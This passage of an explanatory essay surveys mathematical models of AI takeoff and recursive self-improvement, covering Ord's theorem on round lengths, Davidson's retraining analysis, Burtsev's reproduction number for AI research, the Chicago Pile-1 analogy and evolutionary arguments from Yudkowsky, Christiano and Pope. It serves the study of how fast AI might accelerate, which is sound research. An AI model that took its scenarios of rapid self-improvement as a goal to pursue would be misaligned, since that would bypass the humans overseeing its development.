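- algorithmic efficiency: 1% more capability
- capability: 0.3% faster research and 0.3% more income
- training compute and data together: 1% more capability
- chips for research: 0.4% faster research

Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, with an elasticity of 0.5. Each efficiency gain therefore leads to another half as large, then one a quarter the size of the first, and so on, which doubles the effect of anything that speeds up research.

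| Term | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 1 × 0.3 × 2 | 0.60 |
| Income spent on training compute and data | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |
| Income spent on chips for research | 1 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 2 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 1.14 |

The core loop would die out on its own, but income brings the total above 1. The income term, in the middle, doesn't involve research. If it were large enough, AI could accelerate just by earning money and spending it on larger training runs.

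The calculation assumes that 1% more income brings 1% more new chips and new data. This assumption comes from the economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which a country saves and invests a fixed share of its income. If 1% more income brought only 0.5% more new chips and data, the last two terms would halve, the total would be 0.87, and progress would slow.

Income can mean a country's GDP or a single company's revenue, and the evidence for the two differs greatly. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. A loop through company revenue could therefore already be operating while a loop through GDP is still negligible. Nobody has yet estimated all the elasticities that the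 full condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues leave that condition out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Models built around compute

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, presents a formal model that links AI progress to the economy. Its central assumption is that AI systems trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of the tasks that people do. The model therefore needs a rule for converting compute into automation, but not a separate account of what makes AI intelligent.

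Much depends on what Davidson calls the FLOP gap, the distance between the training compute at which AI starts to affect the economy significantly and the amount at which it can do every task. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.) *GATE* adopts this idea and measures the gap in factors of ten. If the gap is 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates a quarter of the tasks that people did at the start, and if it is 8, an eighth.

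Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. At that pace, AI would cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude in about three and a half years and a gap of 8 in about seven. These estimates exclude any feedback from automation to the growth of compute. That feedback has longer to operate before automation is complete if the gap is wide. The size of the gap is very uncertain, and *GATE* lets users choose from a wide range.

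Epoch AI's model differs most from Davidson's later work with Halperin in how it sets investment. It assumes a social planner, a single decision-maker who divides the world's resources between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation will take, so it can start building factories years before they pay off. Real investors would do this only if they were equally confident. An optional version makes the planner uncertain about the compute required, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation.

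*GATE* also limits how far software and hardware can improve. As either approaches its assumed maximum, the same research effort produces less growth. When half of the possible doublings are complete, that effort produces half as much growth as it would without the limit. A separate limit on heat caps the world's usable compute at about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. That is nearly seven million billion times what one Nvidia H100 chip can do in a year, so the cost of expanding quickly matters long before heat does.

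The model leaves out research that raises productivity outside AI. In models of this type, growth often levels off after full automation, because the economy can add more machines and AI workers but does not get better at using them. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, AI also speeds up research in the rest of the economy. This is one of the feedback loops that can push growth past the threshold.

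### When chips set the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute for experiments as the only input to research. This compute replaces researchers in Jones's equation, so extra AI labour makes no difference and software alone cannot cause an explosion. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

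Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. From this and their equation, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If the horizon is doubling every seven months and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will then double every 14 months.

They checked one part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose almost linearly with compute and with a similar slope in both families, though it flattened somewhat among the largest models. The check supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not test whether research depends only on compute, the assumption that rules out a software loop.

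Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress takes place after the slowdown.

This model takes its spending path from a company forecast, so spending does not respond to AI progress. If more capable AI brought in more money for chips, compute could grow faster, and so could the time horizon. Progress could therefore accelerate through this added income even if software improvements alone can't cause an explosion.

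### From national economies to AI laboratories

Solow's assumption describes a country that invests part of what it has already produced, but AI laboratories pay for most of their research with investors' money, ahead of revenue. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one could count a laboratory's whole budget as its income and estimate how much extra money a gain in capability brings in from customers or investors. That number might be well above the one-for-one rate for a while, since one impressive system can convince investors that much larger profits will follow. It could also drop to zero if investors lost confidence, even while the technology was improving. Growth models with a steady savings rate don't include either case.

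AI spending cannot grow faster than the economy for long. An industry that spends 1% of world output and triples its spending every year would need all of the world's output in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Spending would have to slow down before then, unless AI were raising output at a similar pace. The feedback loop through company revenue therefore eventually depends on the much weaker loop through GDP.

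A single laboratory can double its order for chips without much effect on their price, but if every laboratory does so, the price rises and the extra money buys less. *GATE* allows for higher costs during rapid expansion but has no market prices, wages or interest rates, so researchers cannot check its predictions against real ones. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model also leaves out competition, which might lead companies to build sooner than a planner would or to hold back a system they could release.

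Rising costs like those in *GATE* slow the chip loop but do not stop it. The cost per chip depends on how many chips the industry adds relative to what it already has, so an industry twice the size can add twice as many chips at the same cost per chip. Electricity and building permits do not necessarily work this way, since a region's spare power does not grow just because demand from data centres does. Epoch AI acknowledges that the costs in its model do not fully capture limits on energy and advanced chipmaking.

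Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Companies can often build elsewhere, so cancellations on that scale mostly cause delay. But if power or permits held the number of new chips constant regardless of laboratories' income, extra income could no longer speed up the growth of compute. The total in the three-term example would then be at most 0.9, even if income still bought as much data as before, and progress would slow.

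## Generation times and reproduction numbers

The growth equations leave out the generation time, the wait before one improvement helps to produce the next. Epidemiologists and nuclear physicists describe feedback loops with two numbers, the reproduction number (R) and the generation time (T). In an epidemic, R is the average number of new infections that one infection causes, and T is the average time it takes to cause them. In a nuclear chain reaction, R and T describe fissions (splits of atomic nuclei) instead of infections.

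After a time t, t/T generations have passed, and one original case has led to R^(t/T) cases in the latest generation. Suppose each patient with one disease infects two people after ten days, while each patient with another infects an average of 1.2 people after one day. After 30 days, the first disease has 8 new cases and the second has about 237. A disease with an R of 0.9 dies out whatever T is. So R alone determines whether the loop grows, but its speed depends on both R and T.

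### Doublings that take less and less time

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, built an early model in which the rounds get shorter. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing power would halve every four years as long as the number of computer scientists stayed the same. Once there were machines as capable as those scientists, they would add to the number, and twice as many scientists would halve the cost in two years instead of four. Cheaper computing would in turn let the same budget buy more machines. In symbols,

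dc/dt = sx and d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

where c is the size of the research community (people and machines), x is the computing power a dollar buys, and s is spending. Both c and x start at 1, and 0.173 is the value that makes x double every four years when c is 1. At s = 1, a year's budget would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price.

Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years at s = 1, after 11.1 years at a tenth of that spending and after 21.5 years at a hundredth. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because prices keep falling. He took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down, and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

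Ord reduces this to a simpler example in which digital researchers do all the work. Each time computing speed doubles, they think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, so speed at the end of each round equals 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. This is the growth equation with p = 2, the same exponent as in the 1960 population forecast.

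Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to switch to a new chip.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

From year 3.5 onwards, every doubling takes three months, so speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year, but never becomes infinite. The two columns are identical until three months before the singularity, so nobody could have detected the minimum from the speeds recorded up to then.

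The example also assumes that doubling computer speed halves the time to the next doubling. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky tests a similar assumption by imagining that engineers at the chipmaker Intel could use only computers from 1998. He thinks anyone who expected their progress to fall to about its 1998 rate would be "way off base". Researchers who run on computers would benefit more from a faster machine than people who use computers as tools, but even they would have to wait for factories to make each new chip.

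### How quickly the rounds must shorten

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this speed-up is necessary for a technological singularity, an idea that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he began by assuming that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the world's computing power, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to that power. Under these assumptions, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date.

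Moravec considered his assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. If computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, growth still reaches infinity in a finite time. Computing power could grow this way if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. If total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

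The same distinction appears in a series of rounds. Suppose the first round takes two years, and each later round is shorter in proportion to the speed of the machines that carry it out.

| Speed in round n, relative to the first | Length of round 3 | Length of round 10 | Time for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(n−1) | 6 months | 1.4 days | 4 years |
| n² | 2.7 months | 7.3 days | 3.3 years |
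| n | 8 months | 2.4 months | Infinite |

In the last row, the rounds shorten too slowly for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. The doubling times under the rule A log A shorten in the same way.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact border between speeds of improvement that lead to a singularity in finite time and speeds that don't. If the speed at round n is n log n, it is too slow, while n (log n)² is fast enough. The border lies between them, along a chain of ever more logarithms (n log n log log n and so on). The integral test gives the same border for the growth equation.

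These results specify how fast the rounds must shorten, but give no reason to think that they would. In a mailing-list message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999), the programmer Hal Finney argued that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He wrote that returns would diminish and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. In the Jones model, β and λ represent these effects.

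### Ord's theorem

In August 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* combined the length of rounds and the size of gains in a single theorem. Let round n take a time Tₙ and add an amount ΔAₙ to the quantity that is improving. The total then reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... is infinite

If the round times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays bounded however many rounds take place. If the round times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before then.

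Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord illustrates this with two examples, to which one can add numbers. In the first, round n lasts 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, about two months from the start, it has 620 digits. But the round times sum to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second example, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity after about eight years and five months, but when 99% of that time has passed, A has gained only about 460.

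The first case is far more explosive for almost any practical purpose, although only the second reaches infinity in finite time. The theorem establishes little beyond whether a curve does this, and is more useful for identifying what causes it in a model. The rounds must keep getting shorter, and ever larger gains per round cannot substitute for that.

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so it leaves out the time each round takes. At p = 2 and k = 1, with A starting at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit and adds A², A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but never becomes infinite. Doubling times are misleading for the same reason, because in this example they shrink towards zero even though every round takes equally long.

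Laboratories test many ideas at once and adopt them at different times, rather than working in separate rounds. Ord also considers a version in which A grows continuously but each gain speeds up research only after a delay. If the delay is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but A cannot become infinite in a finite time. The theorem's conclusion therefore also holds for overlapping projects, provided each gain needs some minimum time before it contributes to the next.

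Such a minimum seems likely. According to Ord, the loops that could contribute to self-improvement take anywhere from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. An agent that keeps rewriting the software around its own model completes each loop very quickly, but would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

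If rounds have a minimum length and each brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace that depends on human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data might set this ceiling well below the best intelligence that is physically possible.

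Ord doesn't regard slower kinds of growth as safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would still bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

### Retraining

AI laboratories train each new generation of models from scratch, which is an obstacle to shorter rounds. In early 2025, training a leading system took about three months. Tom Davidson examined this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough.

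Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. In the growth equation, this number is 1/(p − 1). His central estimate for fully automated research is 5, which corresponds to p = 1.2, though the number of doublings could be as low as 2 or above 10.

To double the pace of the whole loop, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do that by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a more capable model in the same time. It therefore needs six doublings of efficiency, five to speed up research and one to shorten training, and p falls to about 1.17. If the first doubling of efficiency takes equally long either way, the singularity comes only 19% later than it would without retraining. Retraining causes a larger delay when acceleration is very fast.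 If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the number needed to two, and the singularity comes 71% later.

Davidson also simulated the period after full automation, with software at first improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. When the simulation included retraining, half the computing power went to research and half to continual training.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Months to infinity, no retraining | With a 30-day first training run | With a 100-day first training run |
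|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, a much bigger effect than the 19% in the simpler calculation. The simulation starts with software improving ten times faster while training runs are still as long as before. In the simpler calculation, the laboratory has been shortening its runs all along as research sped up. The size of the delay therefore depends on whether automation arrives suddenly or gradually.

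Neither calculation covers improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a finished model, which could make the explosion faster. The simpler calculation also lets training time shrink without limit. Forethought's note warns that retraining could slow progress much more if laboratories cannot spread training across their chips well enough. By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum time for the full round would rule out the singularity, though progress would still accelerate before reaching that minimum.

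### The first nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky has long compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction to argue that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent once it passes a threshold. He and Nate Soares return to the comparison in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In 1942, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked uranium and graphite beneath the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, some are absorbed, and some split further nuclei. A smaller share of neutrons escapes from a larger pile, so adding bricks raises R. The number of neutrons collapses in a pile below the critical size, stays constant at that size and grows above it, according to Université Paris-Saclay. Operators can adjust R with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

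On 2 December Fermi had a rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing. R was now 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, and then Fermi shut it down.

At an R of 1.0006, one doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at once and cause the next fission much sooner than that, but about 0.65% emerge later, typically after several seconds, and raise the average. Below an R of about 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows. Above that level, the neutrons released at once are enough to sustain growth. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this narrow margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes.

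AI research could behave similarly, since it also has fast and slow loops. In an invented example, each unit of improvement leads to 0.9 further units a day later, through better software around the model, and 0.2 units six months later, through retraining. The reproduction number is 1.1, so improvements multiply, but they take just over six months to double because growth depends on the slow loop. If the fast loop alone produced all 1.1 units, the reproduction number would be the same, but improvements would double in about a week.

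The reactor therefore only partly supports the idea of a sudden jump, which requires short generations as well as R above 1. The pile's behaviour changed completely when R passed 1, but slowly enough for people to stop the reaction by hand.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the story mainly to contrast what Fermi's team knew with what people know about AI. The team knew about the late neutrons and could calculate both R and the danger point before reaching either. If Anyone Builds It argues that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. That is hard to dispute for R, which nobody has measured for AI research.

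### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, worked out what one would need to measure. His variable x is capability at research, measured by how much the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 in x means that the tasks cost about 1% less. It grows according to

dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

where b is the basic pace of research, which depends on staff, money and chips. The term f(x) shows how productive direct work still is at capability x, and falls as the remaining problems get harder. The last factor is the boost from AI. It depends on capability one generation time earlier, because an improvement must first reach a working system.

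Two quantities determine R. The hardening rate, h, is the percentage by which direct work becomes less productive when x rises by 0.01. (Burtsev writes it as σ, which elsewhere stands for the elasticity of substitution.) The realised gain, g, is the percentage by which the same rise makes later research more productive through AI. Burtsev splits g into a × χ, where a is the potential gain and χ (chi) is the share of it that remains after testing, review, training and deployment.

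Now imagine two identical laboratories, one of which happens to find an extra improvement and takes a small lead, ξ (xi). Its remaining problems are slightly harder, which slows it down, and one generation time later its AI is slightly more helpful, which speeds it up. If both laboratories are progressing at speed v, the lead changes at the rate

dξ/dt = v × [gξ(t − T) − hξ(t)]

The lead stays constant if g equals h, grows if g is larger and fades if g is smaller. The reproduction number is therefore

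R = g/h = χa/h

For example, suppose a is 5 and h is 2. If half of the potential gain survives, g is 2.5 and R is 1.25. If only 30% survives, g is 1.5 and R is 0.75. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but the laboratory makes worse use of the AI's output in the second. A laboratory with many human reviewers can still have a high χ if they work efficiently. A highly autonomous laboratory can have a low χ if most of its results fail when tested.

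In the fully automated Jones model, g equals λ and h equals β. R therefore equals r, the return to research, and R > 1 is the condition economists use for acceleration.

### Speed and delay

The speed v multiplies both terms in the equation for the lead. If doubling a laboratory's staff and chips doubles its speed, problems get harder and AI becomes more helpful twice as quickly, so R doesn't change.

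Fast progress is therefore no evidence that R exceeds 1. Suppose one laboratory cuts the cost of research tasks by 63% a year with an R of 0.8, and another cuts it by about 10% a year with an R of 1.1. The first laboratory's extra gains fade, even though its progress looks more like an explosion. The second laboratory's extra gains multiply, but with h = 2 and a generation time of six months, a lead takes almost 40 years to double, so the feedback would not be visible on a chart of its progress.

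A larger research effort does make gains multiply faster when R is above 1, but only up to a point. If R is 1.5 and the generation time is six months, the annual growth of a lead depends on the pace of research as follows:

| Pace of research (v × h, per year) | Growth of a lead per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 121% |
| Unlimited | 125% |

At an unlimited pace, the laboratory makes full use of each improvement as soon as it arrives, then waits for the next. Its lead grows by a factor of R every generation time, as an epidemic would, which here means a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 a year. To go faster, the laboratory has to raise R or shorten the wait. Cutting the wait to three months would raise the limit from 2.25-fold to about fivefold a year.

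This result fits Ord's theorem, although Burtsev reached it in a different way. In both models, a fixed delay limits how much research effort can achieve.

### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev simulated several scenarios to show how R might change over time. He set present capability to 0 and the limit of current methods to 1. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across many tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence, which is well beyond that, at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date he chose to be broadly in line with surveys of experts. The generation time is six months in every scenario, and only *a*, the potential gain from AI, differs.

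| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary take-off | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The years illustrate how the equation behaves and are not forecasts. Burtsev says there is no direct evidence for the value of a, the shape of f(x) or how quickly χ rises with capability. The years also depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. Moving superintelligence from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the 72 years in the first row to 32. In the two fastest scenarios, the formulas give an R above 1 from the start (1.5 and 3.75), so these scenarios assume that improvements were already multiplying in 2026.

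The order of the results is more informative than the dates. In the second row, R stays well below 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by almost 22 years. In the third, R rises above 1 only briefly and falls back below it well before AGI, but the capability gained in that time remains. Feedback shortens the later period much more than the earlier one because its effects accumulate.

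In every scenario R eventually falls towards zero, because h grows without bound as x approaches 1. This follows from the assumption of a fixed limit. A new architecture or training method could move the limit outwards and push R back above 1, so progress could come in several bursts.

### Laboratories that exceed 1 together

So far R has described one laboratory, but improvements also spread between laboratories through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose each of three laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own, and each unit of improvement in one also leads to 0.2 units in each of the other two. Each unit then produces 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 units in the next generation, so gains multiply across the group even though they would fade within each laboratory in isolation. When the laboratories differ, Burtsev uses the largest eigenvalue of the table of transfers,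 the same test that applies to linked sectors of the economy.

He compares three invented arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts with an R of exactly 1. In the second, an open group of laboratories shares a great deal, but each starts with an R below 1. The third has competing blocs of countries, which put in 50% more effort than the open group but pass improvements on slowly. The blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 for the open group and 10.4 for the closed laboratories. The open group then needs 2.8 more years to reach superintelligence, while the blocs need about 4.5 and the closed laboratories 6.1.

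These results depend on the amounts of sharing Burtsev chose, so they are not evidence that openness speeds up progress in practice. The sum also overstates what sharing adds if the receiving laboratory would soon have found the same improvement itself. Still, a regulator who measured R at one laboratory at a time could miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Infections, neutrons and improvements

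Epidemiologists can count cases, and each case of a disease is much like the next. Improvements have no natural unit, so R can depend on the one a researcher chooses. In the example with g = 1.5 and h = 2, R is 0.75 and the lead shrinks as a percentage, because Burtsev's scale is logarithmic. In plain units of efficiency, the gap between the two laboratories grows, and the corresponding R is g/(h − 1) = 1.5. Both values are correct on their own scales, so anyone who reports that R is above 1 has to say which scale they used.

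Improvements also vary greatly in size. A reactor involves so many fissions that their average reliably predicts what the next ones will do. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of their estimated progress in language models to two changes. A value of R averaged over small software improvements could be almost useless for predicting the effect of the next new architecture. There have also been too few generations of leading models to average out such differences.

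Contact tracers can often find the one source of an infection, but an AI improvement may depend on a dozen earlier ones, and a laboratory might have made it without any of them. Researchers therefore cannot find R by counting which improvements led to which, so Burtsev defines it by how much faster research would go if capability were slightly higher. This is a causal effect, which benchmark scores do not measure.

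Infected people also recover, whereas a laboratory can keep using an improvement indefinitely. AI progress with R below 1 continues, where an epidemic would end, because people keep adding new improvements to the old ones. A closer comparison is a nuclear pile below the critical size with a steady outside source of neutrons. The reaction cannot sustain itself, but it multiplies the neutrons the source supplies. Each one leads to 1/(1 − R) neutrons in total, counting itself, or ten when R is 0.9.

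AI research may run out of good ideas, much as an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Epidemiologists can estimate when an epidemic will peak. In the simplest model, a disease with an initial R of 2 starts to decline once half the population is immune. Burtsev's hardening rate plays a role similar to immunity, but nobody can calculate when R will fall below 1 for AI research, because nobody can count the undiscovered ideas.

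The generation time carries over better, because it can be measured in days or months for a training run just as for a disease. Laboratories have several loops of different lengths, so a single average could mislead, but they know when each training run began and when its model went into use. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report these times, especially for the two main stages of training. Reporting R would be much harder. A laboratory would need to measure how much a better model speeds up its research, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and also know how much harder the remaining problems had become.

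## Evolution, brains and human history as analogies

The Jones model counts AI researchers but has no term for how intelligent they are, and researchers can't estimate one from the economic data behind the model. The clearest case of a large rise in intelligence is the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors over the past few million years. Several writers have used this evolution and later human history to judge how useful greater intelligence is.

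### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Yudkowsky, examines in detail the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which means using the products of thought to improve thinking itself. An AI might design a better algorithm or obtain more hardware, then use what it gained to look for the next improvement. The return is the amount of further improvement that each investment brings. People have reinvested their discoveries in schools, laboratories and computers, but their brains have kept essentially the same design throughout recorded history. The growth record of human technology therefore doesn't show what happens when a mind redesigns itself, the step he thinks matters most for AI.

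One argument for low returns is that most search problems have exponentially many possible solutions, so each equal gain in performance takes a multiple of the effort needed for the last one. An AI that invested work w in itself would then gain only about log w, and improvement would soon dwindle. Chess fits this pattern, since multiplying a program's computing power by a fixed factor adds a roughly fixed amount to its rating. Human evolution does not seem to fit it, because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet Yudkowsky argues that nobody would call the difference in the two species' abilities small.

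### What brain growth implies

The fourfold difference does not measure the benefit of extra brain tissue. Yudkowsky expects that evolution would have taken much less time if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a person, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He attributes most of the difference to better wiring, which he compares to better algorithms.

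The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and further thinking brought little advantage, later generations would save the energy and have smaller brains. Brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky's main inference is that improved wiring made additional brain tissue worth the energy it used. Economists call the equivalent effect in markets the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it in total. When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he stressed that brain growth is evidence about how larger brains affected survival and reproduction, not direct evidence about how intelligence scales with brain size.

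He also argues that if each advance had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the last stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. In his rough figures, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger in the later period, which would make the later advances harder than they appear from the dates.

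Population genetics limits how much harder later improvements in intelligence can have been to evolve. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each new improvement had kept shrinking, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped.

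However, the formula concerns offspring, and small gains in thinking can bring large gains in offspring. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals leads to many more offspring, even if the difference hardly helps with any practical problem. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would partly hide diminishing returns, but doubts that it explains the whole record.

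From this he concludes that AI could improve explosively. Natural selection worked on brains from outside, and he reads the record as showing gains in proportion to the total selection applied, or slightly better. An AI that improved itself would apply more pressure as it became more intelligent. Proportional gains, however, support only a weaker conclusion. If gains are proportional to effort, and effort is proportional to intelligence I, then dI/dt = kI, which is ordinary exponential growth (p = 1). Only the "slightly better" part would push p above 1, and the fossil record is far too rough to measure it. The remaining support for a fast explosion is that k could be large, since a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day, while a single useful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread.

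### Selection pressure and culture

Some people also use the gap between chimpanzees and humans to argue that AI might suddenly become far more capable after a long period of modest progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded to this argument in a 2018 blog post. According to the summary in the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument*, he argues that for most of evolutionary history natural selection did not favour scientific ability or the accumulation of culture, and that both improved quickly in the human line once it did. Chimpanzees are bad at human work partly because their ancestors were not selected for the abilities it requires. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so Christiano does not expect a similar late change in which abilities are selected for.

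If Christiano is right, the history gives little reason to expect a jump, but Yudkowsky's claim that returns did not fall steeply could still be true. A gradual rise could also still be fast. Richard Ngo critically reviewed Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast rise.

The disagreement depends partly on whether developers, too, could overlook a simple change with a large effect. In a discussion titled *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one participant thought it obvious that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, since humans evolved somehow. For the participant, the open question was whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent. The Transformer is a mild example of a change that was found late. Researchers had worked on LSTMs for years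 before it replaced them, and in Gundlach and colleagues' tests the switch cut the compute needed to reach a fairly easy target by a factor of about eight. Developers can evidently miss large improvements for a long time, though an eightfold reduction in compute is much less dramatic than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

Another explanation attributes most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well on inherited knowledge. The explorers' brains were no worse, but they lacked that knowledge. If language let knowledge build up across generations for the first time, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from a one-time change that a more intelligent AI could not repeat. Language models already benefit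 from that change because developers train them on what people have written.

Yudkowsky sets out this argument at length and replies that humans may be only barely over the threshold. People pass on skills slowly through speech and practice, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill, or a complete researcher, thousands of times. He admits that moving from no accumulation to a little might still matter more than moving from a little to a lot. He thinks growth records alone can hardly settle the matter, but he finds it very hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already passed every such threshold.

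In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the rapid rise in human abilities had causes specific to evolution. An animal learns much faster during its life than its species evolves, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Culture removed this obstacle by letting people pass on what they learned, and human abilities then grew rapidly while genes changed little. AI training has no such obstacle, since developers can keep what a model learns and use it to train the next one. This is a reason to expect steadier progress in AI, but it doesn't establish how fast that progress will be.

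### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. Hanson compared AI with earlier changes in the rate of economic growth, and Yudkowsky compared it with the appearance of human intelligence.

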